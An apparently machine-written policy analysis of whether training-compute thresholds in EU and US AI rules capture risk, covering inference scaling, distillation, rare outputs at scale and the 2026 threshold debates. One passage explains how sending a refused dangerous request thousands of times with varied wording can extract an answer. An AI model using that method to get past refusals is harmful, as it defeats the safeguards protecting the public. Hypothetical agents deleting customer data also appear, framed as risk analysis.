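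AISI's results are less reassuring. All ten models it tested on hacking tasks were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per task, and all six it tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. The tests Ruiloba Portilla used are mostly short-answer questions, which give a model little to check its work against. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis doesn't cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them, which is how an attacker would probably use a cheap model on a problem with a checkable answer.

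Some of AISI's evidence, however, suggests that extra inference helps most when a model already has some chance of success, which depends largely on its training. On the simulated network attack, the oldest of five models stopped improving well before the limit, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models did better mostly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

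### Reasoning as training data

Ord argues that long reasoning can produce training data, which doesn't require anyone to pay for long reasoning at deployment. A developer lets a model reason for a long time about many problems, keeps the best answers and trains the model to give them directly, so the new model can do quickly what used to take long reasoning. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. This is distillation with an improved version of the same model as the teacher, so it avoids the usual limit that a student can't surpass its teacher.

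Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017. It started with a random network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used the network thousands of times per move to look ahead, which produced much better moves than the network's first suggestions. After every 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen.

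After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. By the Elo formula, the gap of 2,130 points means that the version with search would win about 200,000 games for every one it lost, even though both versions had the same weights. The network had learned to play at a professional level without search because search was used in its training.

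Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who won. A language model gets a similarly clear signal in mathematics and programming, but not in most other subjects. Ord thinks the process might also stall quickly, need ever larger models or work only in a few fields.

A regulator could count the compute used to generate the data, as the European guidelines and Aguirre's method both do in many cases, but the amount may be small. A model that uses N parameters for each token needs 2N FLOP to write a token and 6N to train on one. Suppose gpt-oss-20b, for which N is 3.6 billion, wrote ten answers to every problem and trained only on the best. Generation and training together would take 26N, or about 9.4 × 10^10 FLOP, for each token it trained on. With 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit on further training, it could train on roughly a trillion tokens of selected reasoning.

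Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers are already doing this and found only indirect ones. Relative to the Chinchilla advice, models have been shrinking by a factor of 0.58 a year, which makes long reasoning cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year by the median estimate, but that figure is uncertain. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold if one unusual score level is excluded. These trends make the process affordable but don't show whether anyone uses it successfully. Ruiloba Portilla considers the process a more serious challenge to compute thresholds than using extra compute at deployment to increase capability.

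### The computation behind one answer

In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since about 2009. Its research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of computation and later improved it twice, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* ("Proof of an important mathematical conjecture about quantum computers found with the help of AI"). Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, confirmed the result.

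The training compute of the Anthropic model would be the same whether the model had answered in a minute or worked for three days, so it is a poor measure of what went into the proof. A researcher who had tested the model only on quick answers would probably have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

Aguirre's limit adds up all the computation behind an output, so it would include days of work on a problem, but they would barely change the total. If the example model wrote a billion tokens on one problem, that would take 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about nine days on one H100 at full speed. This would add 0.002% to the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP already counted for training. The total would be almost the same as for a one-word answer, although a billion tokens of work can achieve far more.

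Current compute thresholds don't count inference separately, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026). A regulator could do so, but the count would still measure how much computation an output took, not its consequences. The quantum computing proof took days of computation, and anyone can read it safely. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts didn't expect to exist, and that it doesn't change how engineers build quantum computers. The single word "yes" takes a billionth as much computation as a billion tokens, but it can cause a $1 billion loss if it restarts a pump that has no safety valve.

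More computation could even make that answer safer. An agent that spent an hour reading the plant's maintenance records might discover that the valve is missing and answer "no". In that case, a rule that discouraged long computations would increase the risk.

### Rare outputs at large scale

Inference-time compute also determines how many outputs people get from a model, and so how often rare ones occur. If each output is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful output in k is again 1 − (1 − p)^k. With repeated attempts at a hard problem, someone has to find the one correct answer among thousands of failures, but nobody has to search for a harmful output. If an agent deletes a database on one run in a million, the customer will notice the missing data without checking the other runs.

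Testing reveals only fairly common faults. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 outputs, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. If a developer runs those tests and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But a service that produces 100 million outputs a day could still produce nearly 100,000 harmful ones.

The number of outputs could soon be much larger. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If 100 million agents each took 1,000 actions a day, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance would happen about 100 times a day. A developer who tested a million actions before release would have a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

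These outputs may not be independent, which can make the harm worse. Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If an unusual error message leads one agent to delete a storage volume, and a cloud provider sends that message to thousands of customers on the same morning, many agents could make the same mistake within minutes.

People can also look for rare outputs on purpose. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who sends the request 3,000 times, with small changes in wording, has about a 95% chance of getting an answer, and can easily spot it because it isn't a refusal. A provider can notice thousands of similar requests and block the account, but not if the attacker runs the model on their own computer. With a small model, the whole search might then take a few hours on a single chip.

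## How well compute thresholds work as a filter for risk

The compute thresholds in European and American law are filters. They pick out models for a closer look, and what happens next depends on what the examiners find. A cap would forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute. Training compute can be too crude a measure for a cap and still be good enough for a filter, because a filter's mistakes are less serious.

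Suppose a model has a probability π of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause a loss L. A rule prevents a share d of that loss and costs c for each model it covers. The rule is worth having if

π × d × L > c

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss, L, of $10 billion (all these figures are invented). A safety assessment that costs $10 million and prevents half the loss is worth doing if more than one model in 500 is dangerous. A ban prevents the whole loss, but the public also gives up the good the model would have done. If that good is worth $2 billion, a ban makes sense only if more than one model in five is dangerous. A regulator who thinks the chance that a model is dangerous is between 1% and 10% should assess it but not ban it, and can reach that decision with a very rough proxy.

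### Heim and Koessler's case for the filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best metric available for this first selection. It correlates with capability and, more loosely, with risk. A developer can calculate it easily and can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model.

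They also describe a link between compute and harm that doesn't involve misuse. More people use a more capable model, and they rely on it more heavily, so more is at stake when it fails. Compute can therefore indicate how much is at stake, but only on average and only because of how people respond to better models.

Another advantage is that outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the compute figure without seeing the developer's secrets, though this is not yet common practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European and American rules it examined rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer used. But those records don't cover a developer's own data center, and no single company sees all of a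 job that a customer has split among several.

The last advantage is that compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers, though how well depends on prices. At 30% of full speed, an H100 chip needs about 9 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $19 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.9 billion, which it could not. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper, more small companies rise above any fixed threshold.

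Heim and Koessler want thresholds to help regulators see where large-scale risks might arise and to make companies put enough effort into understanding those risks. A threshold could also trigger precautions, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. But Heim and Koessler think tests of the model, not compute alone, should determine which safety measures it ultimately needs, because compute is "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". They also think most rules for AI shouldn't depend on training compute at all.

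### Hooker's case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects the thresholds to fail, mainly because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep outperforming large ones. For example, Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) easily beats BLOOM (176 billion), and Llama 3 (8 billion) beats Falcon (180 billion).

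These examples compare parameters, but the gap in training compute can be much narrower. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The Llama model has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but by the formula 6ND it took about a fifth of the training compute. It is still a clear example of a better model trained with less compute.

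Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP instead of some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so they can't say whether either figure is right. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorized private data, grow with model size, but they already occur in models far below both thresholds. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold of the time, so the rule was a precaution against future models. Hooker thinks governments should say openly which future risks they have in mind, especially when they have few technical staff to spare for the harms of current models.

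Finally, a loosely defined count of compute encourages manipulation. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to aim for it.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds. The two sides agree on much if a threshold is used only to select models. Both consider compute an imperfect proxy that will become even less reliable as training methods improve, and both want regulators to use other measures as well.

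Hooker still disagrees with Heim and Koessler about what the first filter should be. Hooker would replace compute with a risk index built from several measures, and would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released that year so that it adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler answer that a first filter must use something people can measure early and easily, which rules out performance tests. They are right, at least for duties that begin before training ends. Hooker's index could work well as a second filter, once the model exists.

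With a percentile threshold, a developer planning a large run couldn't be sure whether it would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors released. A rule that selects the top 5% of models would also select the same share each year, whether none of that year's models were dangerous or half were.

### Dangerous models missed and harmless ones caught

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. To estimate how often it might miss dangerous models, suppose that a dangerous ability takes a typical developer 10^26 FLOP today, and that efficiency varies as widely as Mertens and colleagues found, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose also that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what share of models that only just have the ability would fall below each threshold.

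| | Missed at 10^25 FLOP | Missed at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6% | 50% |
| After a year in which efficiency triples | 20% | 78% |
| After a year in which efficiency rises tenfold | 50% | 94% |

A threshold set at the compute typically needed for a dangerous capability will, from the start, miss half of the models that have it. A regulator therefore needs to set the threshold well below that level, and progress in training methods can use up a tenfold margin within a year. In practice, the threshold could miss fewer models at first, because efficiency varies less among the largest developers. It could also miss more, because developers train far more small models than large ones, so an unusually efficient small model is more likely to appear.

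Training compute thresholds also miss some models that gain capability from extra computation at the time of use. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. A threshold of 10^25 would catch only the first model.

As training budgets grow, more models pass a fixed compute threshold. In 2024 Hooker expected the European threshold to affect only a handful of models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Each one creates work for its provider and for the officials who read the results. If most of these models are no more dangerous than hundreds of others already in use, that work takes attention away from the few that are.

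Models below a compute threshold aren't necessarily harmless. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the regulator fears. If it's a known ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, the threshold should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. If the regulator fears an ability that nobody has seen yet, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs, because the largest models are the most likely to have it. A regulator who worries about both can't address them by moving a single threshold.

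Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Experience might show that models above it pose little risk, which would justify raising it. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions can cope with attacks and failures, neither of which is related to how developers train models.

The European rules include a correction for each error. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most capable, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The Commission can designate a missed model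 only if somebody notices it, and a small developer has no duty under the systemic-risk rules to report a model if its training compute is below the threshold and nobody has found anything alarming in it.

### What counts as training compute

The AI Act's preamble counts computation from all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance comes from pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, though the highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

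The second of these arguments is weaker than it was, because developers now spend far more compute after pre-training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, so they would have the same figure if only pre-training compute were counted, even though K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking.

Counting fine-tuning compute changes a model's legal status only when the model is near the threshold. If a model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, fine-tuning that adds 14% brings the total to 9.1 × 10^24, which is still below the European threshold. Fine-tuning that adds 50% brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, and the provider has to notify the Commission.

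Even a complete count of training FLOP may understate what later training achieved, because it measures only the compute used. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If later training adds 14% to a model's compute but improves it as much as a fivefold increase would, the official figure still rises by only 14%.

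Reused models are harder to account for. Ansari reports that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to reach high capability while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, build with parts of existing models, or expand a trained network into a larger one instead of training the larger one from scratch. In these three cases, somebody has already done much of the computation. The fourth way is to use far more compute when running the model, which adds nothing to the training total, however carefully regulators define it.

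If regulators count the compute used to train every earlier model, a hobbyist who spends an afternoon adjusting a large published model appears to have trained a very large model, but if they leave it out, a company can build on that same model and report a small number. The European guidelines leave out the compute used to train a parent model. This makes the figure easier to calculate, but it treats a model distilled from a very capable one as though it had been trained independently.

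In September 2026 Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none attached any duty to inference. Governments could add one, for example by making cloud companies verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, much as banks check their customers. Ansari examined 20 possible measures for monitoring or controlling inference and found that 15 could draw on technology already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and monitoring people's queries intrudes on privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

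### The European threshold in 2026

Pressure to change the European threshold began soon after the Act passed. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the American level, and review it periodically.

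In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on classifying models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Their subjects included the compute threshold, safety benchmarks and a model's reach. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and Ansari's September survey listed 10^25 FLOP as the figure in force.

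The threshold now has more serious consequences than when the lobbying began. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove many of the newly caught models from the systemic-risk rules, as well as the 400-billion-parameter example model. In the calculation above, this change raised the share of dangerous models missed from 6% to 50%. A higher threshold is easier to defend if the Commission actively looks for dangerous models below it, which takes staff and agreed criteria.

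### The American dispute over 10^25 FLOP

American laws and bills usually add a test of the company's size. The California, New York and Illinois laws reserve their fullest duties for developers above a revenue threshold. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that two House members published in June 2026, would place federal duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expects those companies to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

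President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, so no amount of training compute obliges a developer to take part. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in the same month the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Congress had passed no federal AI law at the time, so officials acted without a compute threshold in federal law.

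Also in June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal rules. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a heavily funded developer that has little revenue yet. In October, Anthropic began showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework.

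David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the bill's compute threshold. He wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he added that compliance costs would burden small firms more than large laboratories, which could protect established companies from competition. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

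Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. A training run of that size costs roughly $19 million, so many startups could cross the threshold. But under the framework's criteria, a startup that crossed it would have no duties until it also met the revenue or spending test. If the bill keeps those criteria, it would exempt most of Silicon Valley for as long as those companies stay fairly small, though successful startups could eventually grow enough to be covered. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million and 0.02% for one that earned $50 billion. The burden would be proportionally heavier for the smaller company, although it could probably afford it.

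Anthropic says the low figure reflects what is currently known about how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, and that this amount may fall. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP now will take 10^25 in two years. If it rises threefold a year, the same drop will take a little over four years. A threshold of 10^25 would still cover such a model then, while a threshold at today's frontier would have missed it for most of that time. The framework also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

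The bill would use compute only to help decide whom the rules cover. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable risk of a near-term disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. To halt the model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The power to stop a model would depend on an estimate of harm, which is what the government cares about but is much harder to produce than a compute figure.

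The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, according to CNA.

### Tests and rules for companies

Capability tests are a more direct measure of risk than training compute. They can show that a small model is unexpectedly good at hacking or that a large one lacks that skill. But testers need a finished model, and the results depend on which dangers they look for and how much computation they let the model use. Testing every model would be expensive, so regulators need a cheap way to choose which to test first. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used.

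The number of users is a better guide than training compute to the total damage an ordinary mistake could do. But nobody knows that number before release, and it is little help in judging a model that a few experts use for dangerous work.

Rules that apply to companies avoid some of the problems of counting FLOP. A threshold set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would probably have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model, but a test of research spending would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released. Research spending also includes the experiments, failed runs and internal tools that a FLOP count for one model leaves out. Companies already record their revenue and spending, and auditors can check those records.

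Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models built by small organizations. Many specialized biological models take 10^24 FLOP or less to train, and their developers are often universities with no AI revenue. Both parts of Anthropic's test would exempt these developers, as would the American state laws. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models pose significant risks and expect other laws to deal with them, which works only if governments write those laws.

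For harms that depend on where people use a model, the EU has rules that apply regardless of training compute. They cover AI in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, so a small model in one of those settings can be subject to stricter requirements than a large one that recommends films. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).
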